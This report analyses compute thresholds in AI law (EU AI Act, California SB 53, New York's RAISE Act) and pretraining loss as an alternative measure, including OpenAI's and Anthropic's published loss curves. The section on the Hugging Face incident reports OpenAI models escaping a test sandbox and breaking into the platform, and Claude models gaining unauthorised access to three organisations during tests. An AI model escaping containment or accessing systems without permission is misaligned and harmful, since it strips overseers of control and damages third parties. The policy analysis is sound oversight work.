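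Counting conventions have little effect on trends measured over long periods. If Gundlach's figures omitted half the compute of the newest models, correcting the error would reduce the total gain since 2012 from 3,360-fold to 1,680-fold, but the annual rate only from 2.1-fold to 2.0-fold. Over a single year, the same error would turn a true gain of 2-fold into a measured gain of 4-fold. Studies of progress up to 2023 are also fairly safe from this error because their data end before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Estimates based on the past two years are more vulnerable because they cover a short period and include models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

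Correcting a counting convention can distort the trend too. If a database began to include synthetic data for new models but left its older entries unchanged, the newer models would look less efficient by comparison. Publishing both totals for the same models during the changeover would let readers see how much of the difference came from the new rule.

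## What compute thresholds in law catch and miss

Several laws use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. Two trends change what such a threshold covers after lawmakers set it. Training methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute. The largest training runs also keep growing, so more models pass the threshold each year.

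### Thresholds and duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act has two levels of obligations for general-purpose models. The lower level applies to all of them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties.

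The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and so poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

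The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, but it has not done so. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the figure as 10^25 in October.

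Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain that model without becoming a provider, although using the same compute to train a new model would bring the company under the systemic-risk duties.

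If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the limit becomes a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. Secrecy by the original developer can therefore lower the modifier's limit. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 10^26 if the total were public but 30 times lower if it were not. Few companies come near either limit. Even the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 5% as much chip time as V3 itself.

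The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one above that threshold. Its developer must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

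According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised the revenue test from its original $100 million in response to opposition to the bill. The same analysis shows that any frontier developer must report incidents. But the committee's later hearing paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the whole law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which understates its scope.

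New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue tests but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the U.S. House have also adopted California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires developers to get a licence.

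The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that level and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model on the market to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so the order's main threshold never applied to a released model.

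### Three models under each law

Suppose three hypothetical models are trained with 3 × 10^24, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The first uses about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and the second uses slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B.

| Law | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose duties | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | Same as for 3 × 10^25 |
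| California, revenue up to $500 million | None | None | Basic information and incident reports |
| California, revenue above $500 million | None | None | The same, plus a safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | None | None | Similar to California |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | None | None | Reports to the federal government |

The EU places duties on all three models, while the American laws cover only the largest. The laws differ most on the middle model, which has systemic-risk duties in the EU and none in the United States. Many current models may be in that range. If Anthropic's statement about its training compute is right, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, because the duty to publish a framework applies to the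 developer, but the framework only has to address the company's frontier models.

Each of the three models is at least a factor of three from the nearest threshold, so the 30% error that the EU allows wouldn't push any of them across one. But the first model would pass 10^25 FLOP if it had learned from a large teacher and the law counted the compute used to train the teacher.

### Compute as a first filter

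Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best-known case for using compute in law. They argue that compute should be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Evaluations of those models would then determine which precautions the developer must take.

The argument for compute thresholds depends on four properties of compute. A developer can calculate it from the design of the training run or from chip-hours. It is known early, because a developer has to plan and pay for it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. Outsiders can partly check it through cloud records and electricity use. And it correlates with capability, since models trained with more compute by similar methods usually perform better.

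Compute also correlates with a developer's resources. The final training run on Nvidia H100 chips, at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, costs about $140,000 at 10^23 FLOP, $14 million at 10^25 and $140 million at 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 or more therefore exempts nearly all university groups and hobbyists without a separate rule for them.

The first three properties are weaker than they sound. Rijo writes that legislators favour compute because it is "easy to count and hard to fake", but honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two, and a regulator has few ways to detect a moderate understatement. Still, compute is much easier to measure than alternatives such as the likelihood of a catastrophe, and a twofold error matters little for a filter meant to separate models that differ a thousandfold.

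How low to set the threshold depends on the duties that follow. If crossing it requires only a notification and some tests, a low threshold makes sense, because including a harmless model adds little burden, while missing a dangerous one could do great harm. If crossing it brings audits and legal liability, including a harmless model becomes a heavy burden. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* counts the high threshold among SB 53's strengths, but the law's duties are light, so by this reasoning California could set a lower one.

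### A fixed number drifts in two directions

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data, new architectures and extra computation when the model answers can all make a small model outperform a larger one. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations don't correspond to any known danger. Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold as the field changes and combining it with other measures of risk.

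The evidence on algorithmic progress shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Reason Foundation warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, a rate that matches an older estimate for image recognition. Estimates for language models are faster. The table shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, if each rate had held since then:

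| Efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold fall in compute | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 4.4 years | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2.7-fold a year | 2.3 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold a year | 1.3 years | 4 × 10^23 |

At the two faster rates, a model as capable as those the order's drafters had in mind would now be below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A law meant to cover a fixed level of danger would therefore need a threshold that falls over time.

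Many supporters of laws with compute thresholds want them to cover only the few most advanced models, which requires a threshold that rises over time. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, 10^26 FLOP was about five times the size of the largest known training run in 2023, and several developers can now afford a run that large. The Center for Data Innovation complains that the threshold will cover too many models and also miss capable ones. Both complaints are fair, but raising the threshold to cover fewer models would miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Lawmakers first have to decide whether they are regulating dangerous abilities or the leading developers.

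Forecasts of model counts show how quickly the first problem could grow. Rijo cites Epoch AI's count of 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which fits the 2028 forecast for that threshold.

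Both forecasts start from outside estimates of compute. If those estimates have been too high, as Anthropic's statement suggests for some Claude models, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than forecast. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. With that threshold, their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. A relative threshold keeps the workload stable, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals train.

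Distillation weakens the link between a model's ability and its own training compute, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason not to rely on training compute alone. The Center for Data Innovation extends the argument to quantisation, pruning and sparse upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. These three are less of a problem under EU law because it counts the compute used to train reused parameters.

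To respond to drift, the Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, and it has to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

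### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In autumn 2026, the choice between the two thresholds became a dispute about federal law. Anthropic had drafted a bill that would regulate models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the House draft's threshold. Politico obtained a copy in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Compute would thus determine which models the bill covered, but blocking a model, the most severe consequence, would also require meeting the harm test.

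David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that on 30 November, after Dario Amodei had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks also argued that safety rules impose fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than start-ups can.

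The economic point is sound, since a safety framework costs about as much to write for a company with one model as for a company with ten. The claim about Silicon Valley is much less convincing for now. A developer that has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP has paid roughly $14 million for the final run and probably more than that for experiments. In June 2025, only 12 developers had published a model trained with that much compute. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the forecast for the end of 2028 would mean about 40 to 110 developers, still a small share of the companies that work on AI.

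Sacks's argument that the threshold is far too low also depends on which models count as the frontier. If leading models range from the 10^27 FLOP cited in the dispute to below 10^26, as Anthropic's statement suggests, a threshold of 10^26 covers only some of the models it was supposed to identify.

A lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's models under the law, so the proposal would burden the company. It would also cover rivals that train efficiently, and Anthropic already has the staff and procedures that a new competitor would have to build. Sacks has a different interest, because venture capitalists invest in the start-ups that a threshold of 10^25 might reach. He has also argued that cheaper, more focused models put useful pressure on the large closed developers. The backers of 10^26 in the states and the House get a short list of regulated companies, which makes a law easier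 to pass and administer.

A test of company size would answer Sacks's objection better than a higher compute threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt start-ups, but it would also exempt any efficiently trained model from a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic has described its proposal as aimed at large developers, so the two sides may disagree less about exempting small companies than about how large a developer must be for the rules to apply.

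### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The public evidence suggests this was mainly because of how the law defines an incident, rather than its 10^26 compute threshold.

A state official told the legislature in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That threshold is based on harm, so a model trained with ten times as much compute could have done the same thing without triggering a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety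 evaluation OpenAI was running. The committee's hearing paper puts the threshold for financial damage at $1 billion.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. If Wiener is right, California could have covered the incident without changing its compute threshold.

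The threshold could still matter in other cases, because SB 53 defines critical incidents in terms of frontier models. An incident caused by a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP isn't reportable, however much harm it does. OpenAI hasn't published the compute of the models involved in the break-in. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own tests. If those models were below the threshold, the law would have excluded these incidents even with a much broader definition of harm.

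A lower threshold doesn't guarantee that developers report incidents either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package distribution service, and has not said whether it reported its June breach of an Australian health portal. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the EU duty covers.

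In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom released the state's own recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing during and after training, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

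Standards for all companies would make any compute threshold less important. They would also fit Newsom's reason for his 2024 veto. KQED quotes his warning that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later, he still signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The new recommendations are not law yet, and their cost to small developers will depend on how demanding the baseline is.

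### Accounting near the line

A developer whose training compute is just above a threshold benefits from any counting convention that brings the total below it. At 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, counting 10% less compute removes the EU's presumption of systemic risk and the work that comes with it. Honest developers have this incentive too, because they must choose a convention wherever the rules are unclear. They may also change how they train so that less of the compute counts.

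Other laws with fixed thresholds have led firms to stay just below them. Many French labour rules take effect when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. If AI developers behaved the same way, the training compute they reported would cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

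There is no well-documented case of a developer choosing its accounting to avoid a compute threshold, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Most large developers keep their totals secret, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is too imprecise to show whether models cluster just below a threshold. The European Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

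Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP isn't evidence that it avoided the legal threshold. The company publicised this to support a threshold that would cover more of those models, and efficient training adequately explains the low compute. Evidence of avoidance will probably have to come from regulators, who can compare a developer's documentation for several models and see whether its method of counting compute changed when a total approached the legal threshold.

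Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to choose a favourable counting convention by specifying what to count and by spreading duties over several thresholds. If one duty began at 10^25 FLOP, another at 3 × 10^25 and a third at 10^26, a developer whose convention brought its count just below one threshold would avoid only the duty that starts there.

### Capability, size and combined tests

A law could rely on direct tests for dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The Frontier Model Forum already has a relative definition, quoted by Rijo, in which a frontier model outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The performance required by such a definition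 rises as models improve, and a strong distilled model is included regardless of its compute.

Capability tests come too late to govern training, since the model has to exist first. Their results also depend on which tests the developer runs and how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try very hard. The EU addresses this by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable unless the provider proves otherwise. Poor testing then hurts the provider's case, although the provider can still present low scores as proof that its model is harmless.

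Tests based on the developer's size are easier to apply because companies already have accountants and auditors to establish their revenue. A revenue test also spares the start-ups that Sacks worries about. But revenue measures commercial success, so a well-funded laboratory with no product or revenue could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and have only the lighter duties under SB 53.

Spending on AI research is a better guide to what a company can build than a model's compute total, and it includes the experiments and discarded runs that the total leaves out. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a spending-based trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, partly because some risks come from how a company behaves and not from the properties of one model. The Hugging Face incident supports their argument, because the failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored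 a model it had not released. Spending has accounting problems too, since companies have some freedom over what they classify as AI research.

A proposed California ballot initiative combines a compute threshold with several other tests. The California Attorney General's text of the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. It also includes a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

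*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years. When a law sets several conditions, its coverage depends heavily on whether a developer has to meet all of them or only one. New York's original RAISE Act required both 10^26 FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million. At the H100 prices used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and would have met both conditions. If compute prices halved, the same run would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law, although the model would be just as capable.

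A developer can avoid a law that requires several conditions together by falling below any one of them, but has to stay below all of them if one is enough for the law to apply. The second kind of law also covers more harmless models. SB 53 requires both high compute and high revenue for its strictest duties, so a total just below 10^26 FLOP is enough to avoid them for that model. In the EU, a model just below 10^25 FLOP can still be designated because of its benchmark results or number of users, so favourable accounting protects a developer less there.

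## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss is the average error a base model (the model after pretraining and before post-training) makes in predicting each token of text it wasn't trained on. Unlike a compute total, it measures a result rather than inputs, so it is the same whether or not anyone counts the teacher model, the rejected samples or the abandoned runs.

Loss also falls with any improvement in pretraining, whether from more chips, better data or a better algorithm. A compute threshold could cover Gopher and miss a model that reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute, while a loss threshold would treat the two alike. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss now indicates its abilities far better than its training compute does.

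### OpenAI's loss curve

Leading developers rarely publish their loss figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives those of the base models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same collection of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The post calls loss "log-perplexity".

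A loss figure is easier to interpret as a probability. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. ("Typically" refers here to the geometric mean over all tokens.)

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
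| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The case for using loss, as 机器之心 summarises it, is that loss reduces broad ability to one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, could warn of abilities nobody has tested for, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

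Loss also avoids differences in thinking time. A reasoning model's benchmark score depends on how much it may write before it answers, but a base model's loss is measured with one forward pass for each token of the test text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working, doesn't lower the model's loss.

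According to the same summary, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though this is a guess rather than an observation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore have the same weakness as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since neither number corresponds to a known danger.

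### A sevenfold speed-up and its possible causes

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased internal model out of the fit.

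OpenAI would get from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks at the faster rate, or almost a year and a half at the older rate.

The sevenfold figure is sensitive to small changes in the early rate because that rate is so low. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. With the later rate held at 0.156, an early rate of 0.039 gives a fourfold speed-up and one of 0.016 gives a tenfold speed-up.

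The early decline was also uneven. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but it was unusually large, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute. Some of the plateau therefore reflects which models OpenAI chose to train, and is weak evidence about the quality of its methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Loss depends on both compute and algorithms, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects without the compute figures.

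One explanation for the speed-up is that AI systems have begun to help with the research. If coding agents let a team run more experiments, it should find improvements to pretraining sooner. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, objects to a similar explanation for why Anthropic's benchmark results began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's rate of improvement had also about doubled in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker and nobody credited them. This objection concerns benchmark results, so agents may still have helped to lower OpenAI's loss in 2026.

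Another explanation is that gains from earlier research arrived late. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research using many more chips than it had used for earlier runs. gw considers this the leading explanation.

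The average over the whole period gives this some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.041 a year, which is nearly twice the early rate but about a quarter of the late one. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue or get faster if AI assistance is the main cause. The internal model's lower loss fits both explanations, because gw expects several larger runs in succession.

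The speed-up could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Whether an artefact is plausible depends on how OpenAI calculated the loss.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Because loss is averaged over tokens, it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one tokenizer treats "chocolate" as a single token, and a model gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of −ln(1/4), or 1.39. Another tokenizer splits the word in two, and a second model gives each part a probability of 1/2. The whole word again has a probability of 1/4 and a total loss of 1.39, but the loss per token is 0.69.

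The same thing happens over a longer text. Suppose two models give a text of 1,000 bytes exactly the same overall probability, e^−200:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model B's loss per token is 25% higher, although it predicts the text just as well. Its tokenizer produces fewer and longer tokens, so it spreads the same total over a smaller number. Loss per byte is the same for both because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

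loss per byte = loss per token / average bytes per token

Compression also shows that the models are equal. A program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the total loss divided by ln 2. For either model, that is 289 bits, or about 36 bytes.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) gives loss's dependence on the tokenizer and vocabulary size as one of the main objections to a limit on loss. This is a good objection to loss per token, but a developer can remove it by reporting loss per byte.

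A change of tokenizer may also affect OpenAI's curve. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 per GPT-4 token. OpenAI would then have made real progress between the two models despite the apparent plateau, and the speed-up in 2026 would be smaller than sevenfold. But the change came almost two years before February 2026, so it can't have caused the steep fall that began then.

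### The choice of test text

Loss per byte still depends on the text. Code is full of repeated names and fixed patterns, so a model usually predicts it better than it predicts conversation. Training on more code can also lower a model's loss on code. Raschka mentions that developers may still be improving the share of code in their training data. If OpenAI raised that share in early 2026, its models' loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

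Loss also depends on how much earlier text the model is given. A model has more information for predicting a line of code when the line follows 100,000 tokens of the same project than when it follows 1,000. Two developers who use the same test file and unit could still get different losses because they cut the file into passages of different lengths.

Contamination occurs when test text gets into the training data. A model can memorise that text and predict it almost perfectly. If a model's true loss was 0.80 and it had memorised 5% of the test text, its measured loss would be about 0.76. That error equals nearly two years of progress at OpenAI's early rate, or three months at its later rate.

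Private text is the best defence against this. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team calling the company's internal codebase "a very good held out" because it isn't public. The team joked that a model is its loss on that codebase. But because the code is private, no one else can repeat the test. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the text is representative and that none of it reached the training data, for example through company code that employees pasted into conversations with a model.

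The text also determines how much of the loss no model could remove. This is the constant E in the Chinchilla formula, and it makes it hard to convert a fall in loss into an efficiency gain. Suppose the rest of the loss falls with compute as C^−0.178, the rate in Epoch AI's refit of Chinchilla. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would then be worth this much additional compute:

| Assumed unavoidable loss (E) | Removable loss, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Equivalent increase in compute |
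|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 to 0.66 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 40-fold |

The exponent comes from older models and a different kind of text, so none of these increases is a real estimate. The thirteenfold spread between them comes only from the assumed value of E. Using loss avoids the question of what to count as compute, but calculating algorithmic progress from it requires E, and probably the compute totals as well.

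### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, which starts with Claude 1 in March 2023. Its losses are about a third of OpenAI's. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models all had 0.279, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had 0.237.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models predict text three times as well, since a difference in units could explain the whole gap. If OpenAI's figures are per token and its tokens average 3.2 bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is 0.238 per byte, almost identical to Fable 5.2's figure. Even this match wouldn't be evidence that the models are equally good, because the losses would still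 be measured on different texts.

Percentage reductions in pretraining loss aren't directly comparable between model families either. Loss fell by 16% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. Using percentages cancels out the unit but not the unavoidable loss. The same improvement is a smaller percentage when the unavoidable loss is larger. Claude 1 was also a weaker starting point than GPT-4.

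Comparing the shapes of the loss curves is more informative. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then fell 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, by 0.031 a year if measured to Fable 5.2 in September or 0.043 a year if measured to an internal model in November. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last models of each period, but they fit METR's judgement. According to Techkoll, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's flat curve before 2026 may explain part of the difference.

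Anthropic's curve makes a pure measurement artefact less likely, because a different company found a faster fall on different text. It also supports gw's explanation for much of the sevenfold figure, because Anthropic had no comparable plateau before 2026 and its speed-up was far smaller. AI assistance could still explain the speed-up the two companies share, perhaps twofold, but so could larger training runs.

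### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from combining OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns many benchmark results into one number. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 机器之心 report the same scores:

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
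|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in pretraining loss but by 22 points in capability. That capability gap is larger than the 16 points between Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, and the company's strongest internal model in November. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

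Anthropic's own models show the same effect on a smaller scale. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Among the models of 2026, lower loss usually goes with a higher score, but the exchange rate varies a lot:

| Anthropic model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
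| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, while its loss fell by only 0.002. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points, while its loss fell by 0.011. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also scored lower, perhaps because it had received less post-training.

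Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base versions have equal loss, ECI scores rise over time 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of training data, so the choice of text seems to matter little for this question.

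If the same share applied to closed models, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because a developer that could no longer improve its base models would move staff and chips to post-training, which might then advance faster.

### Why the two measures speed up at different times

Loss and capability indices also show progress accelerating at different times. For OpenAI's models, ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, according to nostalgebraist, while loss was almost flat. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in trend in ECI or in its own capability index, MCI.

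The first mismatch has a fairly clear explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that three changes arrived within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more compute for each answer. None of these changes lowers the base model's loss. Progress sped up around that time on three of Epoch AI's four capability measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

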